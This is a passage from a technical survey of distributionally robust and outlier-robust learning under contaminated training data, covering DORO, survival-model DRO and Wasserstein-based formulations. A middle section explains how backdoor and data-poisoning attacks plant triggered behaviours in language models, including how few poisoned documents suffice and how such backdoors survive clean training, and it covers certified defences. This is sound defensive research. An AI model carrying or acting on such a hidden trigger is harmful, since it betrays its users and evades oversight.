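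*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) challenges the idea that label noise ruins methods that emphasise high losses. The researchers randomly mislabelled 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training points and trained ensembles of classifiers that gave extra weight to the points with the highest losses. These ensembles still did better than both ensembles without DRO and a variant that gave the extra weight to random points. The researchers suggest that mislabelled points have erratic losses during training, while the losses of underrepresented groups stay high, so noise is unlikely to dominate the selection. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Shen and Sanghavi's observation that, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, networks fit clean points markedly better than mislabelled ones early in training. The ensembles also had a different purpose, and the researchers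 evaluated them on data from outside the training distribution. The result shows that DRO can still help under moderate random label noise, but it doesn't cover contamination chosen by an adversary.

The closest successor to DORO is the method in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, which includes CVaR-DORO as a special case. The standard loss for survival data, from the Cox model, compares each patient with all the others still under observation at the time of that patient's event. A patient's loss therefore depends on the weights of other patients, so sorting and trimming no longer solves the problem. The method instead uses two sets of weights, adjusting the first to lower the loss, with a cap of 1/((1 − ε)N) per patient, and the second to raise it, with a cap of 1/α times the first. It alternates between gradient steps on the weights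 and on the model.

In a simulation, 8% of the 3,000 training points came from a minority group and 2% were outliers with reversed risk factors. The researchers measured the concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs in which the model correctly predicts who has the event first. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary Cox model was stable but reached only about 0.55 on the group it predicted less accurately. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0, the new method fluctuated widely, as chi-square DRO did. With ε = 0.05, it was stable and reached about 0.70, although ε was two and a half times the true contamination.

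The tests on patient data address both weaknesses of the 2021 experiments. The researchers planted the outliers themselves, by reversing the predicted risks of the 2% or 5% of training patients with the highest risk, and they selected models by the highest losses on validation data, without using group labels. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, linear models trained with the new method had a worst-group concordance of 0.613, compared with 0.574 for chi-square DRO, 0.562 for a Cox model designed to resist outliers and 0.501 for an ordinary Cox model. Standard deviations over ten runs were 0.03 to 0.06. On FLC, a study of mortality in the general population, the new method led chi-square DRO by only 0.631 to 0.626, well within the variation between runs, and its predicted survival probabilities were less accurate than those of the ordinary Cox model. The researchers altered only training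 records, so their validation data apparently contained no planted outliers. If the validation data came from the same contaminated source as the training data, the highest losses would be a less reliable guide for selecting models.

These results make the combination of trimming and DRO more credible, but they don't solve the optimisation problem. The convergence analysis of the survival method is local, so the method could still converge to a poor solution like the one in the regression example. Li and colleagues accept DORO's model of contamination but consider DORO of limited use for learning with provable guarantees, and they offer an algorithm with a proof for a class of linear models. Work on the combination also continues for ordinary losses. In 2026, Huang, Lei and Shi published a nested form of DRO, which the survival researchers describe as independent of their own work.

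## Contamination that trimming by loss does not remove

Trimming by loss works only if contaminated points have higher losses than clean ones, as Zhai and colleagues assume. This assumption fails when the highest losses belong to a small group on which the model performs poorly, or when the model fits the contaminated points well. In the second case, trimming leaves the contaminated points in the training data.

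### Groups no larger than ε

Suppose a group makes up a share g ≤ ε of the training distribution. The cap on compatible distributions then allows both a clean distribution that leaves the group out and one in which every member of the group is genuine. Neither more data from P_train nor a better algorithm can determine which is correct.

The DORO risk is the risk under whichever explanation makes it lower. Suppose the group's share g and the contamination level ε are both 0.01. Model A has loss 1,000 on the group and 0 on everyone else, while model B has loss 0.1 on every point. The DORO risk is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so the learner chooses A. If the group is genuine, the clean CVaR_0.01 is 1,000 for A and 0.1 for B. The bound on worst-group risk doesn't rule out choosing A, because it is vacuous once ε reaches α.

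The problem is worse when the data are actually contaminated. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training points are contaminated and 99 others belong to a group that makes up 1% of the clean data. The group's losses are 3, the contaminated points' losses are 2, and all other losses are below 1. With ε = 0.01, the learner trims all 99 group members and one contaminated point. The learner may have chosen α = 0.01 to protect the group, but CVaR-DORO then averages the 99 highest remaining losses, so it trains only on contaminated points.

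CelebA comes close to this case. Its smallest group, 1,387 photographs of blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training set. Trimming at ε = 0.01 removes 1,628 photographs, which could include the whole group, and trimming at ε = 0.005 removes 814, which could include 59% of it. On CivilComments, trimming 1% of the data could entirely remove any one of three groups: the smallest group, the 2,446 toxic comments that mention Christians, or the 2,265 toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

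These figures are upper limits, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose with trimming, so the learner probably kept many of the blond men. A rough estimate supports this. ERM misclassified about 5% of the test photographs and 46% of the worst group. If that group was blond men and the error rates were similar in training, the model made about 8,100 training errors, about 640 of them on blond men. Trimming 814 of these errors at random would remove only about 64 photographs of blond men. The true number could be higher, because trimming removes the most confident errors first.

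Telling a small group from contamination requires information beyond the losses. Someone could get it by inspecting the 1,628 trimmed photographs by hand, but that is harder with millions of documents.

### Contaminated points that the model fits

The planted points in the earlier regression example had low losses because they pulled the fitted line towards themselves. A backdoor attack achieves low losses without making the model worse on clean data. The adversary adds examples that always pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with an output the adversary has chosen. The model learns to produce that output when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so fitting these examples need not conflict with fitting the clean data.

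The ten-loss example shows how this affects the DORO risk when the tenth point carries a trigger. A model that has not learned the backdoor has a loss of 8.0 on this point, and one that has learned it has a loss of 0. Both models have the same losses on the nine clean points.

| Risk | Ignores the trigger | Has learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean, ε = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
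| CVaR-DORO, ε = 0.1, α = 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

All three risks are lower for the backdoored model. Once the model fits the poisoned point, the learner trims the clean loss of 1.2 instead, and the trimmed risks fall. For the mean, trimming reduces the backdoored model's advantage from 0.80 to 0.13 but does not reverse it. This holds generally, because lowering any loss never raises the DORO risk.

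Measurements on image classifiers also show low losses on poisoned data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tracks the mean loss on clean images minus the mean loss on poisoned images during training on CIFAR-10. The network learns the backdoor more slowly at lower poisoning rates, so this gap is smaller in the early passes over the data. The paper's defence, which selects a subset of the data to train on, reliably excluded the poisoned images when they made up at least 5% of the data. At 1%, it was more likely to include a few, although the attack still succeeded less than 5% of the time.

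### Inputs that clean data almost never contain

A bound on the clean risk gives no useful guarantee about the model's behaviour on triggered inputs. Let δ be the probability under P that an input contains the trigger, and suppose no loss exceeds B. The model's behaviour on triggered inputs can then change its expected clean loss by at most δB, and its clean CVaR_α by at most δB/α. If the trigger occurs in one clean document in a billion, the effect on CVaR_0.01 is at most a ten-millionth of B.

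If δ is zero, two models that differ only on triggered inputs have the same clean risk, and any bound on that risk holds for both. Enlarging a chi-square or KL ball doesn't help, because it only reweights clean data. A TV ball includes triggered inputs, but under the zero-one loss they add the same amount to every model's risk. Once the model is in use, however, the attacker can present the trigger as often as they like.

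Tests on clean data can also miss this contamination. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on web text with up to 0.1% poison. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses a very large body of text. Their backdoored models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without poison.

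The share of bad data, ε, does matter for average performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, explain why one would expect the damage to grow like ε². If the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well defined, contamination moves the fitted parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean risk is flat at its minimum, so a move of that size raises it only in proportion to ε². In their pretraining runs, however, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time, which they attribute to heavy-tailed data. Under any such law with a positive exponent, diluting a fixed amount of poison with clean data reduces the damage. They did not measure whether dilution also prevents backdoors.

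### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor requires a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents. They pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

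The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, with rises above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of the smallest model and 0.00016% of that of the largest. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

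The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. For a model with 8 billion parameters, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The models still behaved normally without the trigger. In a separate experiment, however, continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later safety training, and they studied only a narrow range of behaviours. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

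Hu and colleagues have since found that backdoors can persist through three stages of clean training that turn the models into software agents. At 0.1% poison, the most effective backdoor succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts for the largest model, and on 13% for the smallest. All the models saw the same 100 billion tokens, so size alone made the attack more effective. The largest model remained vulnerable to some extent at 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

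Other work suggests that the number of poisoned examples required depends on the behaviour and the training procedure. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so these runs test dilution less well than the pretraining study does.

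*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that with 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of the planted behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data up to 400,000 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, clean data weakened the effect once the dataset exceeded 64,000 examples, the point beyond which a batch of 128 contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The observation that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a behaviour therefore has limits.

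The theory is less settled. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron and asks how strong a trigger must be when poison makes up a given share of the data. When that share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong if the neuron cannot adapt its features to the data, but only about three times as strong, with no loss of clean accuracy, if it can. The paper offers this as a reason why attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. But in this model a trigger of fixed strength still needs a fixed share of the data, so the result explains why the share matters less, not why it would not matter at all.

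The CVaR-DORO bound depends on the fraction of contaminated data, ε, rather than the number of contaminated documents. With 250 poisoned documents in the largest dataset, ε is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ if we count tokens. The Cauchy–Schwarz form of the bound then gives a gap of 0.13σ at α = 0.01, where σ is the root-mean-square clean loss. If the clean data grow tenfold, the gap falls to 0.04σ, although the same 250 documents may still install the backdoor.

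There is also no practical trimming fraction. At this ε, DORO's training algorithm would need batches of about 619,000 documents to trim even one. Setting ε = 0.001 would discard 260 million tokens, more than 600 times the number of poisoned tokens, and much of the discarded text could be rare but genuine. Trimming could still miss the poisoned documents if the model fits them well.

### Certificates for individual predictions

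A pointwise certificate guarantees that the prediction on a particular input would stay the same under any change to at most r training examples. It applies to any input, including one that contains a trigger, and requires no assumption about losses.

The standard construction comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts using only the example's content. For images, the hash can simply use the sum of the pixel values. The learner trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, because the other examples stay in the same parts. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, each poisoned example can therefore change only a limited number of votes.

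In the worst case, a changed example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe against r changes if the winner leads by at least 2r + 1 votes. For example, if 400 of 500 classifiers choose one answer and 60 choose the next, the lead is 340 and the prediction is safe against 169 changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens these guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers.

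The limit on r depends on how much data each classifier needs. If a task takes n examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can be split into about N/n parts, and training can tolerate a number of poisoned examples of that order. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The tolerable number of poisoned examples therefore grows only in proportion to N. With 100 examples per part, it is at most about 0.5% of the dataset.

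Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, reached that limit on a task where a language model must choose the right software tool. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would require more hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

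Longer texts are harder to certify, because one changed token can alter everything after it. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models on human preference data split into only 20 parts, so they could certify at most nine changes. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token of the answer provably stays the same.

| Model | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes | 9 changes, with run-off vote |
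|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 95% | 70% | 46% | 62% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 45% | 10% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 92% | 67% | 23% | 54% |

With ordinary voting, the certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens against one change by the adversary and at most half a token against nine. Ruling out a particular harmful text is easier than ruling out any alteration to the answer, because the adversary has to win the vote for every token of that text. These certificates averaged 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 against nine.

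The certificates assume that a single poisoned example can take over a classifier, which is usually too pessimistic. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data, far more than nine examples, voting still reduced the success of one attack from 49% to 6%. If each of 500 parts required 250 poisoned documents, as in pretraining, an adversary would need about 63,000 documents to control a majority, but no theorem guarantees that a part would require 250.

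A certified prediction can also be wrong, and dividing the data makes errors on small groups more likely. With 100 examples per part, a group with 1% of the data is missing from more than a third of the parts. DORO instead trains one model, using roughly the usual amount of compute. Under an assumption about the losses, it bounds the model's average loss on clean groups larger than ε.

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems that remain open. A certificate for an ordinary prompt doesn't apply to the same prompt with a trigger, so the system has to compute a new certificate for every input. Their certificates also cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the classifiers in an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, and if that model contains a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's output.

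## Outlier-robust formulations based on transport distance

A ball based on Wasserstein distance allows the training points to move, whereas chi-square and KL balls only allow them to be reweighted. A Wasserstein ball can therefore represent measurement noise, small shifts between training and test, and the gap between a sample and the distribution behind it. Several researchers have combined Wasserstein balls with protection against contaminated training data. Unlike DORO, their formulations take a worst case over the possible clean distributions, so they need a way other than optimism to limit the influence of outliers.

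### Why a far outlier spoils a Wasserstein ball

The p-Wasserstein distance between P and Q is

W_p(P, Q) = inf E[‖X − Y‖^p]^(1/p),

where the infimum ranges over all ways of drawing X from P and Y from Q jointly. Wasserstein DRO minimises the largest expected loss over all Q with W_p(P_train, Q) ≤ ρ. Under mild conditions, this worst case equals

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_{P_train}[ sup_ξ { ℓ(θ, ξ) − λ‖ξ − z‖^p } ] }.

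The multiplier λ sets the penalty for moving a training point. The adversary replaces each training point z with a higher-loss point ξ if the increase in loss exceeds the penalty for the move.

The transport distance depends on how far mass moves, so a small share of the data can make it very large. In the earlier example, nine tenths of the training distribution lie at 0, where all the clean data are, and a contaminated tenth lies at 90. The W₁ distance from the training distribution to the clean one is 0.1 × 90 = 9, and the W₂ distance is √(0.1 × 90²), or about 28. A W₂ ball around the training distribution that contains the clean distribution therefore also contains distributions in which every point has moved by 28. If the outlier moves to 900, the radius must be ten times as large.

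A larger radius doesn't correct the centre either. For squared error (θ − z)² and p = 2, the DRO risk is (√E[(θ − z)²] + ρ)², with the expectation under P_train. The contaminated mean, 9, minimises this risk at every radius ρ.

Wasserstein balls also protect small groups less directly than CVaR does. If a group with share α lies at distance D from everyone else, a W₁ ball of radius ρ contains that group's distribution only if ρ is at least (1 − α)D. A small radius protects against small movements of the data but may do little for a distant group.

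### A distance that ignores an ε share of the mass

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023), replace W_p with a distance that lets the learner alter an ε share of the mass for free:

W_p^ε(P_train, Q) = inf { W_p(P′, Q) : TV(P′, P_train) ≤ ε }.

In the example, the outlier falls within the tenth of the mass that the distance ignores at ε = 0.1, so the distance to the clean distribution is zero. Their adversary first perturbs the clean distribution by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance and then contaminates an ε share of the result. In both cases, P stays within W_p^ε distance ρ of P_train.

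This ball alone is too large, because it contains distributions with an ε share of their mass anywhere at all. For an unbounded loss the worst case is then infinite, as it was for the TV ball. Nietert and colleagues therefore require every candidate to belong to a class G that encodes an assumption about clean data, typically a bound on the covariance matrix:

inf_θ sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] : Q in G and W_p^ε(P_train, Q) ≤ ρ }.

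### The excess-risk bound

Let θ* be the model with the lowest clean risk, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of its loss, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between data points. Let t be the greatest W₁ distance that any distribution in G can move when someone deletes a 2ε share of it and rescales the rest. For p = 1, the excess clean risk of the learned model θ̂ is at most

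L(2ρ/(1 − ε) + 2t).

The proof resembles the one for DORO but uses a supremum. P is one of the candidates, so the clean risk of θ̂ is at most its worst-case risk, which is at most the worst-case risk of θ*. Every candidate Q is close to P_train, and so is P, so Q and P are close once we ignore a 2ε share of the mass. Since both belong to G, the ignored mass cannot lie very far away, and W₁(P, Q) is at most the expression in brackets. The expected loss of θ* can therefore differ between P and Q by at most L times that expression.

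The bound depends on the loss of the best model, whereas the DORO bound depends on the moments of the loss at θ̂, which the adversary can influence. The proof does not use the fact that P is the clean distribution, so it also applies to any shifted test distribution that belongs to G and lies within W_p^ε distance ρ of P_train.

For d-dimensional data whose covariance matrix is at most the identity, t is of order √(dε). An ε share of such data can lie about √(d/ε) from the mean, and deleting it shifts the distribution by a transport distance of about ε√(d/ε) = √(dε). The excess risk is then at most a constant times L(ρ + √(dε)). If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, ε√(d + log(1/ε)) replaces √(dε). At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the contamination term from 1 to 0.10, ignoring constants.

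For p = 2 and a smooth loss, the bound under the covariance assumption contains √d instead of √(dε), so this term doesn't shrink with ε. The deleted share again lies at a distance of about √(d/ε), but W₂ averages squared distances before taking the square root, so this share contributes about √(ε · d/ε) = √d. If the data have lighter tails, the term shrinks with ε again.

### The dual and the convex program

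The set of distributions with bounded covariance is not convex, so Nietert and colleagues solve a modified problem. They first compute a rough estimate z₀ of the clean mean by averaging the middle third of the values in each coordinate. They then replace the covariance bound with E_Q[‖z − z₀‖²] ≤ σ², where σ is of order √d, and use a one-sided form of the distance that removes an ε share of P_train and rescales the rest. The worst-case risk becomes

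inf over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ^p + CVaR_{1−ε}[ sup_ξ { ℓ(θ, ξ) − λ₁‖ξ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖ξ − z‖^p } ] },

where the CVaR is over training points z. As in ordinary Wasserstein DRO, λ₂ is the price of moving a point. The other multiplier, λ₁, charges for every point's distance from the robust centre. CVaR_{1−ε} drops the ε share of points with the lowest values, as an adversary would who may leave out that share.

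CVaR normally gives outliers more weight because they have high losses. Here it applies to the loss minus the distance penalty, and for a distant outlier the penalty can exceed the loss. The outlier then has one of the lowest values, so CVaR excludes it.

To isolate the effect of λ₁, we set ρ = 0 in the earlier example, with z₀ = 0 and σ = 10. The candidates are reweightings of the training data that give the outlier at most a ninth of the weight. The moment constraint also limits this weight to σ²/D² for an outlier at distance D. The table shows the resulting estimates under squared error; the correct estimate is 0.

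| Position of the outlier | ERM | Worst case, no moment constraint | Worst case, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 | 0.11 |

The outlier's influence falls as its distance increases beyond 30. At distances of 30 or less, the constraint has no effect, and the pessimistic learner does slightly worse than ERM.

The dual requires ρ > 0 and a distribution that satisfies both constraints strictly. The supremum over ξ inside it can still be hard to compute. Nietert and colleagues turn the problem into a finite convex program when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data point, the data space is closed and convex, and the training points lie in its relative interior. Absolute error in linear regression qualifies because it is the maximum of two linear functions, and so does the hinge loss if the adversary can move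 inputs but not labels. Squared error and the usual losses of neural networks don't qualify. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of training points times the number of concave pieces, and a sum of absolute errors over k outputs has 2^k pieces.

The learner also needs some knowledge of the corruption. Upper bounds on ε, σ and the size of the small perturbations are enough for a guarantee, but looser bounds give a weaker guarantee. To match the guarantee available when all three are known, the learner must know, up to constant factors, the size of the perturbations and at least one of ε and σ. If it knows ε, it can double its guess for σ until some distribution satisfies all the constraints.

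### Objections and what the moment constraint changes

Li and colleagues argue that this formulation suits outliers in the test data better than contamination in the training data, and they raise three objections. They state the problem without the class G, and this omission matters for two of the objections.

Their first objection is that the excess-risk bound grows with the dimension of the data. This growth is unavoidable for general Lipschitz losses, since Nietert and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. In their construction, all training points lie at the origin, but an ε share of the clean distribution consists of widely scattered points (x, y) that either all satisfy y = x or all satisfy y = −x. The adversary has replaced exactly these points, so the learner can only guess which relation holds, and a wrong guess adds about L√(dε) to the excess risk.

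However, the contamination term falls to √(kε) if the loss of the best model depends on only k linear features of the data. A linear model's loss depends only on its prediction and the label, so k is at most 2 and the term is of order √ε in any dimension. This result covers the linear models for which Li and colleagues prove their own guarantee.

Part of the objection still holds. The computable version of this sharper result constrains the whole covariance matrix, allows only Huber contamination, and needs a better estimate of the mean, for which Nietert and colleagues require ε ≤ 1/12. The radius must also cover the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from, which is of order √d N^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes 1,024 times as much data. Nietert and colleagues obtain a rate of N^(−1/2) for certain smooth losses and well-concentrated data, but with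 an extra term of order √d that doesn't go to zero as ε does.

The second objection is that the formulation can't express robust mean estimation with squared error when p is below 2, because without a moment constraint the objective is infinite for every θ. For p = 1, the adversary can use the whole radius to move a share δ of the mass by a distance ρ/δ. This adds about ρ²/δ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

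With the constraint, the objective is at most (σ + ‖θ − z₀‖)², so it is finite. A short calculation suggests that it is still of little use. The adversary can exhaust the second-moment budget at almost no transport cost by sending tiny amounts of mass very far in opposite directions. The expected squared error under Q is then

σ² + ‖θ − z₀‖² − 2(θ − z₀)·(m − z₀),

where m is the mean of Q. If some candidate has mean z₀, the worst case is at least σ² + ‖θ − z₀‖², and θ = z₀ minimises it. The learner gets back the rough estimate it started with.

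The published bounds don't help here either. The bound for p = 1 requires a Lipschitz loss, and squared error is not Lipschitz. The bound for p = 2 covers squared error, but under the covariance assumption it only guarantees that the estimate is within O(√d) of the true mean, and the trimmed mean z₀ already achieves this.

Li and colleagues' third objection is that the formulation tends to a variant of CVaR as ρ shrinks to zero. This is correct without the moment constraint, because the one-sided ball shrinks to the set of compatible distributions, whose worst case is CVaR_{1−ε}. With the constraint, the penalty λ₁‖z − z₀‖² remains at ρ = 0, and the formulation reduces to plain CVaR only if σ is large enough that the constraint has no effect. In the table above, the constrained learner's estimate for an outlier at 90 is 1.11, compared with 10 under plain CVaR. But the objection still holds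 for an outlier at 30, which the moment constraint allows.

### Sampling error, noise and corruption in one ball

Bennouna and Van Parys also take a worst case over possible clean distributions, but their "holistic" formulation has no moment constraint. They distinguish sampling error, small measurement noise in every data point, and complete corruption of a few points, and argue that protecting against one may not protect against the others. For instance, shifting every data point slightly can make the KL divergence infinite, so a KL ball that handles sampling error well can fail under noise. A Wasserstein ball handles noise, but it may have to be overly large to cover sampling error.

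One formulation combines a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with KL balls. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball is centered on the training data and contains every distribution Q that can be reached by moving at most an ε share of the mass anywhere and the rest only by a small permitted shift. These are the possible clean samples, before noise and corruption. For each Q, a KL ball contains the clean distributions P′ that could plausibly have produced it, those with KL(Q‖P′) ≤ r. The estimated risk is the largest expected loss over all such P′. Since P′ is the second argument of the divergence, it can give mass to points that the sample missed.

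The worst case is easy to compute in two steps. First, the adversary replaces each loss with the largest loss within the permitted shift, and then moves an ε share of the mass as in the worst case over a TV ball. Call the resulting distribution Q*. No other Q in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball gives stochastically higher losses, so the learner only needs the KL ball around Q*. For any η above the largest possible loss, Jensen's inequality gives

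E_{P′}[η − ℓ] ≥ exp( E_{Q*}[log(η − ℓ)] − r ).

Rearranging this and choosing the best η yields the estimate

inf over η of { η − e^(−r) exp( E_{Q*}[log(η − ℓ)] ) }.

On the ten-loss example with ε = 0.1, no noise and a largest possible loss of 10, the estimate is 2.23 at r = 0 and 3.47 at r = 0.05.

The guarantee comes from the KL part. On uncorrupted data, the probability that the KL estimate falls below the clean risk decreases exponentially with the sample size. If noise and corruption stay within their limits, the uncorrupted sample is one of the candidates Q, so the combined estimate is at least as high as the KL estimate from uncorrupted data and is no more likely to fall below the clean risk.

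In a portfolio selection problem with real stock data, Bennouna and Van Parys report a significantly better trade-off between risk and return than the benchmark methods. But their formulation requires the data space, or at least the loss, to be bounded, and it does not give less weight to points far from the rest. An outlier can therefore still lead the learner to a bad model, as in the squared-error example with a point at 90.

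### Soft removal of mass

The formulation of Nietert and colleagues removes an ε share of the data and leaves the rest at full weight. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2024), replace this sharp cut with a price. Unbalanced optimal transport is a variant of transport in which the mass that leaves one distribution need not match the mass that arrives at the other. Their version measures the distance from P_train to a candidate Q by

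inf over P′ of { W(Q, P′) + β KL(P′‖P_train) },

where W is the transport cost. The learner first reweights P_train to obtain P′, at a price of β per unit of KL divergence, and then moves the mass of P′ to reach Q. Reweighting costs the same however far away an outlier is. In the example with a tenth of the data at 90, removing the outlier costs β log(1/0.9), or about 0.1β, and it would cost the same at 900.

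A ball in this distance contains the clean distribution at a moderate radius, but it also contains P_train itself and other distributions with outliers. A worst case over the ball would favour those. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a function h(z) that is large at likely outliers, such as a multiple of the distance from a robust estimate of the mean. For a fixed price λ on the unbalanced distance, the worst case of E_Q[ℓ − h] is

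λβ log E_{P_train}[ exp( f(θ, z)/(λβ) ) ], with f(θ, z) = sup_ξ { ℓ(θ, ξ) − h(ξ) − λc(ξ, z) },

where c(ξ, z) is the cost of moving z to ξ.

The exponent is positive, so this is the pessimistic KL formula, which without h would increase the weight of points with high losses. Soft removal of mass only lets the clean distribution into the ball, so h provides all the protection against outliers in the training objective. Wang and colleagues report that without the prior knowledge in h, the method can do worse than ordinary DRO. But h also reduces the weight of a clean group that lies far from the centre.

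The formula for a fixed λ holds under mild technical conditions, as long as f is finite. For a hard radius, Wang and colleagues' proof of equality also requires ℓ − h to be differentiable and concave in the data point, the transport cost to be differentiable and strongly convex, and the optimal λ to be positive. Even then, the problem is hard to solve because the objective depends on λ in a complicated way and is generally not convex in λ. They therefore work with a fixed λ, which also allows non-differentiable losses such as absolute error and the hinge loss.

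Training then needs only stochastic gradient steps. The learner draws a training point, finds an approximate maximiser ξ, and takes a gradient step with weight exp(f/(λβ)). If the loss is convex in θ and the problem of maximising over ξ is concave, the average optimisation error after T steps is of order 1/√T, plus a term that accounts for the maximisers being approximate. Wang and colleagues give no bound on the clean risk of the resulting model.

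### Experiments with far outliers

Nietert and colleagues tested linear regression with absolute error on samples of 10 to 100 points in ten dimensions. They multiplied the inputs by 8 and the outputs by −64 in 10% of the points. Their method had low excess risk when they set ε to the true contamination fraction or to twice that value. Halving or doubling ρ made little difference.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and compared all three methods. The table gives excess risks, with running times in seconds in brackets.

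| Training points | Wasserstein DRO | Nietert and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.230 (0.1) | 0.103 (0.4) | 0.060 (2.7) |
| 2,000 | 0.441 (3.3) | 0.050 (29.8) | 0.038 (4.7) |
| 10,000 | 0.352 (28.9) | 0.033 (1,439) | 0.033 (11.9) |
| 20,000 | 0.380 (110.8) | over 12,000 seconds | 0.031 (22.2) |

Both robust methods remove most of the damage. By 10,000 points they are equally accurate, but the gap in running time keeps growing because the convex program has constraints for every training point.

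This experiment gives little evidence about the transport part of Wang and colleagues' method. They set λ = 10 and h to 5 times the distance from the centre. At these values, and for coefficients of moderate size, the transport cost of moving a point always exceeds the adversary's gain, so the best ξ is the training point itself and the method only reweights the data. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1, and take a typical clean point with an output of 1. With their β of 6, the corrupted version of this point has about one seventieth of the clean version's weight at the true model. If h were zero, the corrupted version would have more than three times the clean version's weight.

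The second comparison used a linear classifier with hinge loss and 100 training points. Wang and colleagues multiplied the inputs of 10 of these points by −C without changing their labels. The table gives the accuracy for different values of C.

| C | Wasserstein DRO | Nietert and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73% | 72% | 92% |
| 10 | 66% | 79% | 93% |
| 30 | 68% | 90% | 96% |
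| 100 | 56% | 97% | 95% |

The method of Nietert and colleagues doesn't help at C = 6 but is the most accurate at C = 100. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CVaR, which filters out outliers only when they are far from the regular data. The one-dimensional example above shows the same pattern. In another test, with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues' method stayed at 92% to 93% accuracy for C between 4 and 30, while Wasserstein DRO ranged from 56% to 73%.

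All of these tests use simulated data with outliers that distance from the centre can reveal. Nietert and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, with 10% of the training labels flipped at random, and saw no noticeable improvement over Wasserstein DRO. They suspect that their set of candidate distributions was too large to be useful in 50 dimensions. Flipping a label also leaves the image unchanged, so the image's distance from the centre does not reveal the error.

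## Handling contamination and test-time shift separately

The outlier-robust transport balls use one ambiguity set for two purposes. The set has to contain the clean distribution, which the contamination hides, and also any shifted distribution that might turn up at test time. Li and colleagues separate the two. Their learner wants to solve the ordinary Wasserstein problem around the clean distribution,

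min_w sup { E_Q[ℓ(w, z)] : W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ },

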